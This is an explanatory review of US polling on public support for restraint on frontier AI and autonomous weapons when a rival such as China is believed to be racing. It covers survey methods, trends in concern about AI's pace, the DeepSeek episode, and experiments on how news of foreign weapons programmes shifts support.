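# Public support for AI restraint when a rival is believed to be racing

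## What counts as restraint, and how is support for it measured?

Restraint, in technology policy, is any choice not to build, deploy or speed up a technology as far as one could. It can take the form of a law, a treaty, a pause or a company's own policy. The debate over restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, and civilian AI. The civilian debate is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Pollsters have asked the public about autonomous weapons since the early 2010s and about frontier AI more recently.

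The standard objection to restraint is that it gives the advantage to a rival, which in current debate usually means China. This objection combines a strategic claim with a prediction about voters. The strategic claim is that a state that holds back will fall behind, which is dangerous. The prediction is that people who fear the rival will stop supporting limits. Either could be true without the other, since voters could keep supporting a limit that sets their country back, or fear could turn them against one that does little harm to its position.

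In Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, argues on strategic grounds that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge, with serious consequences for national security. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has applied the same reasoning to weapons, rating the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of military AI that does not reliably do what people intend, in remarks quoted by Lawfare, a national-security law site. Legal scholar Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects similar statements from Senator Ted Cruz, OpenAI and Google, and finds similar reasoning in Beijing. Political scientist Michael Horowitz makes the argument about public opinion most bluntly. He said in a lecture that Americans' moral qualms about autonomous weapons "go away"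 once they hear that adversaries are building them, according to the Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

Critics mostly dispute the strategic half of the argument. Abiri rejects three premises that he says it needs: that a lead won by deregulating will last, that rules slow innovation badly, and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, hold that a race could end in defeat, war or the loss of human control over AI, and they doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. Others dispute how far restraint would set the US back. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the real American advantage is computing power, at about nine times China's, and concludes that the US could slow research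 without losing its lead. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would shift the race by perhaps one or two per cent. Axios (2025) reported that Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, called the argument a "fraud" that serves company profits. These criticisms don't address the public half, because voters who believe that safety rules lose the race may act on that belief whether or not it is correct.

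### What the limits apply to

"Limits on AI" can mean at least five different things. A country can refrain from developing autonomous weapons, develop them but refrain from using them, or join a treaty that also binds other countries. In civilian life, it can regulate AI products, for instance by requiring safety tests before release, or it can slow or pause frontier AI. Slowing is also different from pausing. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running frontier research below its top speed while people keep using existing systems.

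People can support one of these limits without supporting another. A respondent may want the army to develop autonomous weapons as a deterrent, hope that it never uses them, and favour a treaty that would scrap everyone's. Another may want strict tests for medical AI but no slowdown.

Reports of polls often lose these differences. In December 2018 the market research company Ipsos asked people in 26 countries how they felt about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war", and 61% were opposed. Human Rights Watch (2019), which coordinates the campaign that commissioned the poll, announced that most respondents opposed the *development* of such weapons, and its spokeswoman called for a new treaty. Ipsos' own release, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose* (2019), refers only to "use". Most people who oppose using a weapon probably also oppose developing it,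 but the poll contains no evidence on that, and news of a rival's weapons programme might lead some people to support development while still opposing use. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans, avoided the problem by measuring attitudes to developing the weapons separately from attitudes to international co-operation on their risks.

A second source of confusion is whether people have unilateral or reciprocal restraint in mind. Under unilateral restraint, a country holds back whatever its rival does, while under reciprocal restraint it holds back only as long as the rival does too. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, supports a pause in frontier development only as a verifiable global freeze that includes China. Even the campaign group Pause AI, in the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes,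 asks primarily for an international pause under a treaty that China would sign. A pollster who asks only about "a pause on advanced AI" gets the same "yes" from someone who pictures such a treaty and someone who pictures the United States stopping alone.

Limits also differ in how firmly they bind. A hard constraint is one its makers intend to hold whatever the circumstances, while a conditional one can be loosened or dropped when costs or threats change. Reciprocal restraint is conditional by design, since it depends on the rival's conduct. Unilateral restraint can be conditional too. A government might keep a rule regardless of what China does and still drop it in a recession. The wording of a commitment is a poor guide to how firm it is. In 2018 Google published an unqualified commitment not to design or deploy AI for weapons, which Human Rights Watch held up as an example. By 2025, Abiri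 notes, the company had quietly dropped it. Survey answers are ambiguous in the same way, because a respondent who says "ban" may mean "ban for now", and pollsters can only find out by asking a further question.

### One rule, five ways of asking

Suppose a government proposes banning its army from buying drones that pick their own targets. A polling firm wants to know whether the public would still support the ban if a rival's army bought such drones. The firm has five main ways to measure this. The figures in this example are invented.

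| Instrument | What respondents get | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain poll | "Do you favour or oppose the rule?" | 60% favour, 30% oppose, 10% unsure |
| Conditional question | The same people then hear: "And if a rival were buying such drones?" | 45% favour, 45% oppose, 10% unsure |
| Survey experiment | A random half first reads that a rival has begun buying the drones; everyone answers the plain question | 60% favour without the news, 52% with it |
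| Trade-off question | "Which matters more: human control over killing, or keeping up with the rival's army?" | 50% human control, 40% keeping up |
| Conjoint experiment | Pairs of packages with randomly varied features; respondents pick one from each pair | People choose a package 12 points more often if the rival has signed it |

The plain poll measures support on the day but not its causes. The firm could also ask people whether they think the rival is buying drones, and compare those who do with the rest. If the believers favour the rule less, their belief may not be the reason, since people with hawkish views may both suspect the rival more and like weapons more. *AI on the Battlefield?* has this problem, because it found that support for AI weapons correlated with perceived foreign competition but also with favourable views of militarism and of US hegemony. Polling again after the rival's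 programme becomes public helps somewhat, provided the wording stays the same, as the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, advises. Polling the same people both times helps more, because the firm can see who changed their mind, but other events between the two polls could also explain the change.

When the firm asks the conditional question, support falls by 15 points within a minute. But everyone has just answered the plain question. Some will repeat their answer to look consistent, and others will take the follow-up as a hint to reconsider. The firm cannot tell which of these opposing pressures was stronger. Respondents are also predicting their own reaction, and there is reason to doubt people's answers on a similar task. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) examined questions like "does this information make you more or less supportive?" and found that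 people often report how much they support the policy instead of how much their view has changed. This format gets the direction of an effect wrong far more often than one that asks people what they would have thought had they not known the information. An *Errata* note corrects four errors in the paper but does not change this main result. A conditional question asks for a position rather than a change, so it probably avoids the worst of this problem.

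Asking separate groups the plain question and the "even if" version gives a cleaner comparison. In January 2003 the Pew Research Center (2003) asked 611 Americans whether they favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, and 68% did. It asked another 607 whether they favoured it even if US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, and 43% did.

That is close to a survey experiment, the only instrument in the table designed to isolate the effect of the news. The firm randomly selects who reads that the rival is buying drones, so the two halves of the sample should be alike in everything else, and the firm can attribute the 8-point gap to what people read. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a real survey experiment in which researchers varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and the type of enemy for respondents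 in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China.

The experiment shows the effect of one passage on one sample, a few minutes after reading. Some respondents may be reacting to something the researcher didn't intend to convey, because news that a rival is buying the drones also suggests that the drones work. People who already believed the rival had a programme learn nothing new from the passage. If the public has long believed that China is racing, an experiment could show almost no effect even though that belief reduced support for restraint years earlier.

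A trade-off question asks people to consider a drawback that a plain poll lets them ignore. It cannot establish causation, and the answer depends heavily on which drawback the pollster names. Gallup compared two polls, taken within days of each other, on withdrawing American troops from Iraq. The ABC/Washington Post poll asked respondents to weigh restoring order against further casualties. Gallup's own poll named a different trade-off, and the two gave different impressions of what Americans wanted. If the invented firm had set "human control over killing" against "the lives of our soldiers", its 50% might have been 35%.

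In a conjoint experiment, each package might specify which drones the rule covers, whether inspectors can check compliance, what the rule costs and whether the rival has signed. A computer assigns these features at random, so the firm can estimate how much each one adds to a package's chance of being chosen. The method suits the study of reciprocal restraint because respondents never have to say directly that they care about the rival. But they must choose one package from each pair even if they dislike both, so the 12-point advantage could appear even if the public wanted no rule at all.

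### Samples and margins

A poll of 1,000 people will miss the true figure somewhat by chance alone. The margin of error is conventionally given at 95% confidence, which means that if the same poll were repeated many times, about 19 in 20 results would fall within that margin of the true figure. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a share near one half, that is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 people and 5.0 with 381. The Pew Research Center gave 5.5 for a subsample of 381, presumably because weighting the answers to match the population adds some noise.

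The margin of error is wider for a difference between groups than for a single figure. If each half of the drone experiment has 1,000 people, the 8-point gap has a margin of about 4.3 points and is unlikely to be due to chance. With 250 people in each half, the margin is 8.7 points, and the firm can't rely on the gap. Calculated the same way, Pew's 25-point gap on Iraq has a margin of between 5 and 6 points.

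Net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against, can make a change in opinion look larger than it is, because each person who switches sides counts twice. It is +30 in the plain drone poll and zero after the conditional question, a drop that 15 people in 100 switching from favour to opposition would produce.

The margin of error also assumes a random sample, which many polls do not have. Firms that run probability-based panels recruit at random, for example from a list of postal addresses, so that nearly everyone has a known chance of being invited. Opt-in panels consist of people who signed up, often for small payments, and the firm then adjusts the sample to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education. No adjustment can guarantee that people who volunteer think like those who do not. This matters most for estimates of the level of support. A randomised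 experiment on an opt-in panel still gives a fair comparison between its own groups, though the effect may be larger or smaller in the country as a whole. Horowitz (2016) used a convenience sample for an experiment on autonomous weapons and pointed out that its baseline resembled the result of an earlier survey. This resemblance is more reassuring about the baseline than about the size of the effects.

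### Answers without opinions

Few people have thought much about autonomous weapons, and Horowitz observes that their answers on such a subject may be what the political scientist John Zaller calls non-attitudes. On Zaller's account, people hold conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind, which depends partly on how the question is worded. Some researchers attribute much of the resulting instability to vague questions and think that most people do hold real opinions. On either view, a small change in wording can change the results considerably.

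Millar and Moon's *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance* illustrates the problem with a question about whether the government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. Respondents can answer from their views on terrorism without knowing what a phased cyclotron is. Similarly, they can answer a question about building autonomous weapons "to keep up with China" from their views on China. Researchers on autonomous weapons disagree about whether such questions reveal how the public would respond in a real debate or merely lead the respondent.

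People also fall back on party. Polls of Americans on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran conflicted, and HuffPost's *Contradictory Iran Polls Show Why It Matters How You Ask* traced much of the conflict to how fully each question described the deal. Pew's question described it least, and in that poll Republicans were 41 points more likely than Democrats to disapprove. YouGov was the only one of the pollsters to offer an explicit "not sure" option, and 26% chose it. Some equally unsure people must have picked a side in the other polls.

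## Do people believe a rival is racing, and have their views shifted with that belief?

Fear of a rival can turn voters against restraint only if they believe the rival is racing. In a 2025 survey of Americans by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that studies technological competition with China, 85% agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Respondents agreed much less about where the US stood. Some 22% said it was falling behind other countries, 12% that it was moving ahead and 34% that it was keeping pace, while 32% were unsure.

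Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey that asked 3,488 adults whether China or the US was more advanced in developing AI. China was named by 36% and the US by 12%, while 18% rated the two about equal and 33% were not sure. The share naming China was 36% both among people who use AI chatbots and among those who don't, but users were less often unsure (28% against 38%) and more often named the US (16% against 9%).

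A poll published the same month found nearly the opposite. The London firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that just over half of the American respondents saw the US as the dominant AI power. Futurism gives the American figures as 51% for the US, 24% for China and 25% who didn't know. These add up to 100%, so Public First presumably didn't offer an "about equal" answer. That explains at most part of the gap, because Pew's US share would have been only 30% even if everyone who answered "about equal" had picked the US. The samples may also differ, and people may have understood "ahead" differently. Many Americans probably have no settled view of who is winning and answer differently depending on the question. China came out ahead in 11 of the 15 countries in Public First's poll, including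 Canada, Britain and France, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*.

Tuquero (2026) reports in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* that experts in January 2026 mostly thought the US was ahead, but only by months. If they were right, the largest group in Pew's survey was mistaken, though a mistaken belief can still affect how people vote.

### What "important" means

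In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. In Pew's, 43% said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI. Nearly all of the difference comes from which answers each figure counts as "important". Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) gives the full breakdown: 22% extremely important, 21% very, 34% somewhat, 13% not too and 9% not at all. Adding the "somewhat" group brings Pew's total to 77%, two points below Gallup's.

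Someone who calls a lead "somewhat important" shares the goal but may not want to give up much for it. Americans attach more importance to military strength. In the Ronald Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025), 57% called it extremely important that the US have the world's most powerful military. The survey offered no "very important" option, which probably moved some people into the top category, but 57% is still more than Pew's top two categories combined.

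A 0-to-10 scale avoids the problem of labels, but the result still depends on the choice of cut-off. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), from the policy research institute RAND, used such a scale with a nationally representative panel of 2,000 adults in spring 2025. Asked how important it was for the US to lead the world in AI, 37% answered 10 and 72% answered 6 or higher. Asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 38% answered 10 and 72% answered 6 or higher. RAND takes this as a "resounding yes" to whether the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. That reading fits the 37% who answered 10 on US leadership better than it fits those who answered 6 or 7, or the 13% who chose the midpoint.

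In RAND's survey, people who rated themselves more familiar with AI applications thought US leadership more important, but were not significantly more worried about China leading, after controlling for sex, education and age. RAND infers that the wish to lead is partly about the promise of the technology, while worry about China comes from broader views of China as a competitor. The inference is indirect, because respondents rated their own familiarity and RAND did not ask for their reasons. But it fits Millar and Moon's "phased cyclotrons" example, since many respondents may have been answering about China more than about AI. If RAND is right, news of a Chinese advance may add little to the worry of people who already distrust China.

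None of these questions set a US lead against other goals. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) came closer in late September 2026, when it asked 2,140 adults how important several goals should be in the government's approach to AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, the lowest share for any goal Fortune reports. That last share is close to the 43% in Pew's poll, which used the same two categories. Respondents could rate every goal highly, so the poll doesn't show which goal they would choose when two conflict.

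### Beliefs about China since 2018

The obvious test of the prediction about voters is whether concern about AI fell as belief in a Chinese lead grew. The first difficulty is showing that the belief grew.

Brookings (2018) asked 1,535 American internet users in May 2018 which country led in AI. Of these, 21% named the US, 19% Japan and 15% China, while 35% gave no answer. When asked which country would lead in ten years, 21% named the US and 20% China. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (Center for the Governance of AI, 2019) reports a YouGov survey of 2,000 adults conducted a month later. Each respondent rated either the US or China against other industrialised countries. Of those rating the US, 46% said its AI research was above average or the best in the world, and 52% of those rating China said the same of China's. With about 1,000 people rating each country, the 6-point gap is small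 but probably not due to chance.

Americans saw no clear leader in 2018, but in Pew's 2026 survey three times as many named China as named the US. Some of that change may be real, but some may come from differences in the questions. Brookings let people choose Japan, and the 19% who did would have had to answer differently if the only choice had been between the US and China, as it was in Pew's survey. The Center for the Governance of AI never asked for a direct comparison.

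Answers to a question the Ronald Reagan Institute has repeated have moved the other way. The share calling the US the best in the world at developing and producing AI was 17% in February 2021 and 16% in November 2023, then rose to 24% in November 2024 and stayed there a year later. The Institute asked half of the 2,507 respondents in its 2025 survey this question, which gives a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the rise since 2023 is unlikely to be chance if the earlier samples were of similar size. The question does not mention China, and people may have come to rate both countries higher as AI became more prominent. Only 6% answered "don't know", compared with 33% who were "not sure" in Pew's survey.

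Americans seem more pessimistic about their country's future position in AI than about its current one. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports from the same Gallup survey that only 15% were confident the US would have the most advanced AI in a decade. Semafor compares this with 1965, when nearly half of Americans thought their country was ahead of the Soviet Union in space. The comparison may exaggerate the difference in mood because it sets a forecast against a judgement of who was ahead at the time.

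### Concern about the pace

The poll question that best captures a wish for restraint is whether AI is moving too fast, and the available results cover only 2026. Early in the year, six in ten voters told Fox News that the use of AI was moving "too quickly", according to Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also found a majority for that view in February. YouGov (2026), polling with The Economist, found 71% in early May. YouGov found 65% three weeks later and 63% in late July. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports 64% for AP-NORC in late September.

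The drop in May probably comes from a change in the answer options. In the early-May poll, "too fast", "about right" and "too slow" add up to 100%, so YouGov apparently offered no "not sure" option. In the two later polls they add up to 88% and 89%. Among people who gave an opinion, 74% said "too fast" in the second poll and 71% in the third, so there is no sign of a decline or a rise.

The best long-run series comes from the Pew Research Center (2025), which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The "more concerned" share was 37% in November 2021, when the wording was slightly different, and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% by the summer of 2023, in the months after ChatGPT became popular, and was 51% in August 2024. It was still half in June 2025 (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025).

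Other polls suggest that opinion soured again after that. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% of respondents in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Dahlkamp reports that in Public First's polls, the share of Americans who thought AI would make society better fell from 40% in 2025 to 31% in 2026. The change is steepest among adults under 30. The share of them telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) also found falling optimism about AI's effects on the economy and jobs. Americans' top worries in Public First's polling were misinformation, deepfakes and job losses.

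These measures also do not directly capture support for restraint. A person can expect AI to do harm and still think the country has no choice but to build it, or call the pace too fast and mean only that schools or employers are struggling to adapt.

### DeepSeek as a test

A sudden event should reveal more than a slow trend if pollsters asked the same questions shortly before and after it. One such event was the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Public attention peaked on 27 January, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US store, and AI-related shares had fallen sharply in a single day. Commentators called the release a "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans about their technological standing.

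The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, polled 1,228 respondents on 19–21 January, just before the news broke widely. It found 50% more concerned than excited about the growth of AI and 25% more excited than concerned (AIPI, 2025). Asking the same questions again in February would have been a good test of whether the news shifted views, but no such poll appears to exist.

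The polls taken just after the event, by contrast, have no earlier reading to compare with. Issues & Insights' *A 'Sputnik Moment'?* (2025) describes a survey of 1,478 adults on 29–31 January, in which 60% were very or somewhat concerned that China might surpass the US in AI, and 54% wanted the government to invest more to stay competitive. The survey therefore can't show how much of that concern was new.

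Most people may not have noticed the news about DeepSeek. In mid-February the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 2,076 registered voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. In the resulting *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 57% had never heard of DeepSeek and only 7% called themselves familiar with it. Even if the news had changed the minds of 10% of the people who had heard of DeepSeek, the national figure would have moved by only about 4 points, which many polls would miss.

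In the same poll, 74% were very or somewhat concerned that China's rapid advances in AI could threaten national security. But ARI had first told respondents that China's latest models were on a par with American ones. Many of those who expressed concern must never have heard of DeepSeek, and must have been reacting to what they had just been told or to China in general.

Some organisations did ask identical questions on both sides of the event, though months apart.

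| Measure | Before DeepSeek | After DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 51%, August 2024 | 50%, June 2025 |
| Have heard or read "a lot" about AI (Pew) | 40%, August 2024 | 47%, June 2025 |
| US is the best in the world at AI (Ronald Reagan Institute) | 24%, November 2024 | 24%, November 2025 |
| China is the greatest threat to the US (Ronald Reagan Institute) | 49%, November 2024 | 48%, November 2025 |

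Awareness of AI rose, according to the Pew Research Center (2025) trend on how much people have heard about it, but the other measures hardly moved. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2025) reports a survey of about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025. Worry about AI differed little from July to September 2024, and agreement with a statement in favour of accelerating AI rose only very slightly.

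Public concern about AI barely changed after DeepSeek's breakthrough, but beliefs about China as a rival barely changed either, so the episode is a weak test of whether such beliefs affect opinion. It does count against the idea that any widely reported Chinese advance will cause an immediate public demand to speed up.

### Two trends, many explanations

Even if better data confirmed that belief in a Chinese lead and concern about AI had both grown since 2018, that belief could have reduced concern while something else raised it by more. For example, if fear of job losses had added 15 points to the share saying "too fast" and fear of China had subtracted 6, the polls would show a 9-point rise. That rise would seem to contradict the argument that rivalry weakens support for restraint, even though the argument would be correct.

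The two beliefs could also share a cause. More news about AI brings more stories about Chinese models, as well as more about deepfakes and lost jobs, so both beliefs could become more common without either affecting the other. Belief in a Chinese lead might even increase concern about the pace of AI, since someone alarmed by Chinese AI has another reason to want the whole technology to slow down.

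National totals don't show whether the people who think China is ahead also think AI is developing too fast. In Pew's survey, 36% said China was more advanced, and in AP-NORC's, 64% said AI was developing too fast. Because those shares add up to 100%, it's possible that everyone in the first group also belongs to the second, or that no one does.

Comparing groups within a poll gives slightly better evidence of whether the belief affects people's views. In Pew's survey, women were more likely than men to say that China was more advanced, by 41% to 31%, but less likely to call it extremely or very important for the US to lead, by 36% to 50%. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to see China ahead and less likely to stress winning. Believing that the rival is ahead is evidently different from caring a great deal about beating it, and the prediction about voters requires both. But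 men and women differ in many other ways that could produce the same pattern, so isolating the effect of the belief requires a survey experiment.

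## Does a rival's weapons programme make people accept autonomous weapons?

Two survey experiments and two polls address this question directly. In all four, support for building autonomous weapons rose when people heard, or imagined, that other countries were building them.

Horowitz published the earlier experiment in the journal *Research & Politics* in 2016. In 2013, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had found that about 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Horowitz wanted to know how much of that opposition would remain once people heard the arguments politicians were likely to make for the weapons.

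Horowitz gave different groups different versions of the question. In the group given no context, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Other respondents read that the weapons would protect American troops, that they were more effective than other weapons, or that they were not more effective. He also tested the effect of telling people that other countries were already developing them.

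Support rose when people read about other countries' programmes, and it also rose when they read about protecting troops. Protecting troops is a reason to want the weapons whether or not a rival has any, and it applies to other weapons too. In a study of precision weapons, the political scientist James Walsh found that preventing American casualties raised support for using force, according to Shelby, in *Considerations for the Study of Combat-Capable Robots*. When Carpenter asked supporters of autonomous weapons to explain their view in their own words, the most common reason was protecting troops, as reported in Duck of Minerva's *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013). News of a rival's programme may therefore be only one of several considerations that can move people towards the weapons.

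Horowitz's remark that moral qualms "go away" when people hear about adversaries is stronger than his written conclusion that "public opposition to autonomous weapons is contextual", which means only that opposition varies with the circumstances. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka interpret his results as showing that opposition weakens substantially when the weapons offer more military value than the alternatives. The Colgate Maroon-News, which reported the remark, also wrote that cost-benefit arguments raised support even among people who had heard that the weapons were less effective than human forces. But Horowitz says that he told some respondents the weapons were no more effective than others, and that he never described them as definitely worse.

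### The same swing, seven years apart

In August 2018, Brookings used Google Surveys to ask 2,000 adult internet users, "Should AI technologies be developed for warfare?" It then repeated the question with the condition "if we know adversaries already are developing them".

Gallup asked a similar pair of questions in its 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project. It asked about the US developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for use in military conflicts with other countries, and then asked people to consider other nations developing such weapons first (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*).

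| | Brookings, August 2018 | Gallup, April–May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,000 adult internet users | 3,128 adults |
| Technology | AI for warfare | AI-enabled autonomous weapons |
| Condition | Adversaries are already developing it | Other nations develop them first |
| Support and opposition without the condition | 30% and 39% | 39% and 48% |
| Support and opposition with the condition | 45% and 25% | 53% and 32% |
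| Net support | −9, then +20 | −9, then +21 |

Net support rose 29 points in the Brookings poll, from −9 (30% − 39%) to +20 (45% − 25%), and 30 points in Gallup's, from −9 (39% − 48%) to +21 (53% − 32%). The increases are also similar when people with no opinion are excluded, though they made up about a third of the Brookings sample and only about an eighth of Gallup's. Among people who took a side, support rose from 43% to 64% in the Brookings poll and from 45% to 62% in Gallup's.

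Most of the growth was in firm support. In the Brookings poll, "definitely yes" rose from 18% to 29%, while "possibly yes" rose from 12% to 16%. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, "strongly support" rose by 13 points to 25% in Gallup's poll. That accounts for nearly all of the 14-point rise in total support. These totals don't show who changed their answers. Some opponents may have become lukewarm supporters while lukewarm supporters became firm ones.

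When respondents were asked to imagine that other countries had the weapons, opposition fell from 39% to 25% in the Brookings poll and from 48% to 32% in Gallup's. If nobody moved from support to opposition, about two thirds of the original opponents in each poll kept their view. Before the condition was added, a plurality opposed the weapons in both polls. With it, a plurality supported them in the Brookings poll and a narrow majority did in Gallup's.

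### Why the match is not proof

Two pollsters got nearly the same result seven years apart, with different samples and different wording, so the swing is unlikely to be a quirk of one sample or one moment in politics. But both polls relied on conditional questions, and neither compared randomly chosen groups. Both results could therefore share any bias that conditional questions introduce.

The most serious risk is that some people would have changed their answer whatever the follow-up was. Neither poll had a comparison group that heard a different condition, such as "if we know adversaries have agreed not to develop them" or "if the weapons sometimes attack the wrong people", so we can't tell how much of the 29 or 30 points comes from the rival and how much from hearing any reason to reconsider. The wish to look consistent discourages people from changing their answer, so the true effect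 could also be larger than the polls suggest.

The order of the questions may have mattered too. If Brookings published its questions in the order it asked them, people answered seven questions about human values and ethical safeguards, such as codes of ethics and review boards, before the ones about warfare. Those earlier questions are likely to make people cautious, which could have lowered support on the plain question and left more room for the condition to raise it.

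Net support on the plain question, which attaches no condition, was −9 in both 2018 and 2025. This is puzzling, because if believing that other countries are building these weapons moves net support by some 30 points, support should have grown as real programmes became more visible. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that autonomous drones had become an important part of Ukraine's defence against Russia by 2026. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the US within two decades. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) compared two national samples of 1,000 Americans and found that opposition to military uses of AI rose slightly between 2018 and 2020.

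The change in wording may partly explain why support appears not to have grown. The 2018 question asked about "AI technologies for warfare", which covers supply planning and intelligence analysis as well as weapons. Jungherr and colleagues asked about six military uses of AI and found that support was lower for lethal uses and fell as the machine took over more of the decision. A question about autonomous weapons would therefore probably have produced a result below −9 in 2018. If so, support did grow over those seven years, and the change in wording hid it. Growing worry about AI in general could also have offset the effect of a growing fear of rivals.

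But the condition may work mainly as a reminder. Most of Gallup's respondents already expected foreign governments to turn AI against their country, yet about half of the sample opposed building the weapons when the question didn't mention other nations. When it did, that worry may have influenced their answers more. If so, support for restraint depends less on what rivals are doing than on how often politicians bring them up. The polls can't settle this, partly because an "AI attack" could mean hacking or disinformation, which people may not connect with battlefield weapons.

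Both polls asked only about developing the technology. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports a February 2026 poll of 1,976 adults in which 49% supported researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them and only 21% favoured deployment. Someone who supports research but not deployment could reasonably answer either yes or no if asked only about "developing" the weapons. A mention of rivals might lead that person to say yes, as a precaution, without changing their view of what the army should use.

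Support is even lower when the question is about killing. In March 2026, ARI (2026) asked 2,200 adults whether AI weapons may decide on their own to kill, without mentioning a rival; 29% agreed and 57% disagreed. The swing in the Brookings and Gallup polls therefore shows at most that many people want their country to have the technology if others do, not that they favour machines that kill without a human decision.

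### When allies build them too

*AI on the Battlefield?* (2025), a survey experiment, avoids the main weakness of the two polls. The researchers told some of their 2,500 American respondents that rivals, or that allies, were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. Both messages increased support for the weapons, but competition from other countries did not affect support for global co-operation to limit them.

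Together, the 2025 experiment and Horowitz's are good evidence that news of foreign programmes causes some people to favour the weapons. They also make it unlikely that the swings in the Brookings and Gallup polls came entirely from asking people twice. They don't confirm the size of those swings, because the summary of the 2025 experiment reports only the direction of the effects, and Horowitz's convenience sample is a poor guide to their size.

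The result for allies is harder to explain than the result for rivals. The researchers revisited the claim that external threats drive support for "taboo" weapons, and concluded that security concerns can override opposition to them. But few Americans would feel threatened by, say, a British programme. If fear of attack were the whole explanation, news of an ally's programme should have little or no effect on support.

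Another country's weapons programme might instead make people more accepting of autonomous weapons for reasons that don't require that country to be a rival. One is legitimacy. A taboo is easier to keep when respectable countries keep it, and people who learn that friendly democracies are building a weapon may conclude that it is less monstrous than they had thought. Or they may decide that refusing is pointless, since the weapons will exist whatever the US does. An ally's investment, like a rival's, also suggests that the weapons work. Some people may simply dislike their country falling behind anyone, friend or enemy.

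Threat could still be involved indirectly. Allies usually arm because they see a danger, and an American who reads that Japan or Poland is building autonomous weapons may well think of China or Russia. In that case, the ally's programme would raise support by reminding Americans of a shared enemy.

The relative size of the two effects would help to separate these explanations. Suppose news of a rival's programme raised support by 12 points and news of an ally's raised it by 10. Most of the rival's effect would then come from something the two programmes share, and only 2 points from the rival's hostility. If the ally's effect were 2 points instead, hostility would account for most of the rise. This calculation assumes that an ally's programme doesn't make people think of an enemy, so a good experiment would also ask respondents how threatened they felt after reading. It would also help to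 include a group that read about a neutral country, such as Switzerland.

Other research partly supports the threat explanation. Jungherr and colleagues had Ipsos survey 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. People with hawkish views on foreign policy were more supportive of military AI, and so were Europeans who distrusted Russia, as one would expect if threat matters. But the belief that AI is beneficial predicted support better than hawkishness did. In Britain, people who trusted the US were also more supportive, although the researchers had reasoned that trust in the major powers might make military AI seem optional. The British result looks more like following a friendly power's lead than like fear, and it fits the finding that allies' programmes raise support in the US.

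The researchers also found, contrary to their expectations, that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military uses. They suggest that some respondents may see a dangerous technology as one their own side can't do without. All of these findings are correlations, however, and people who already favour military AI may come to see the world in ways that justify it.

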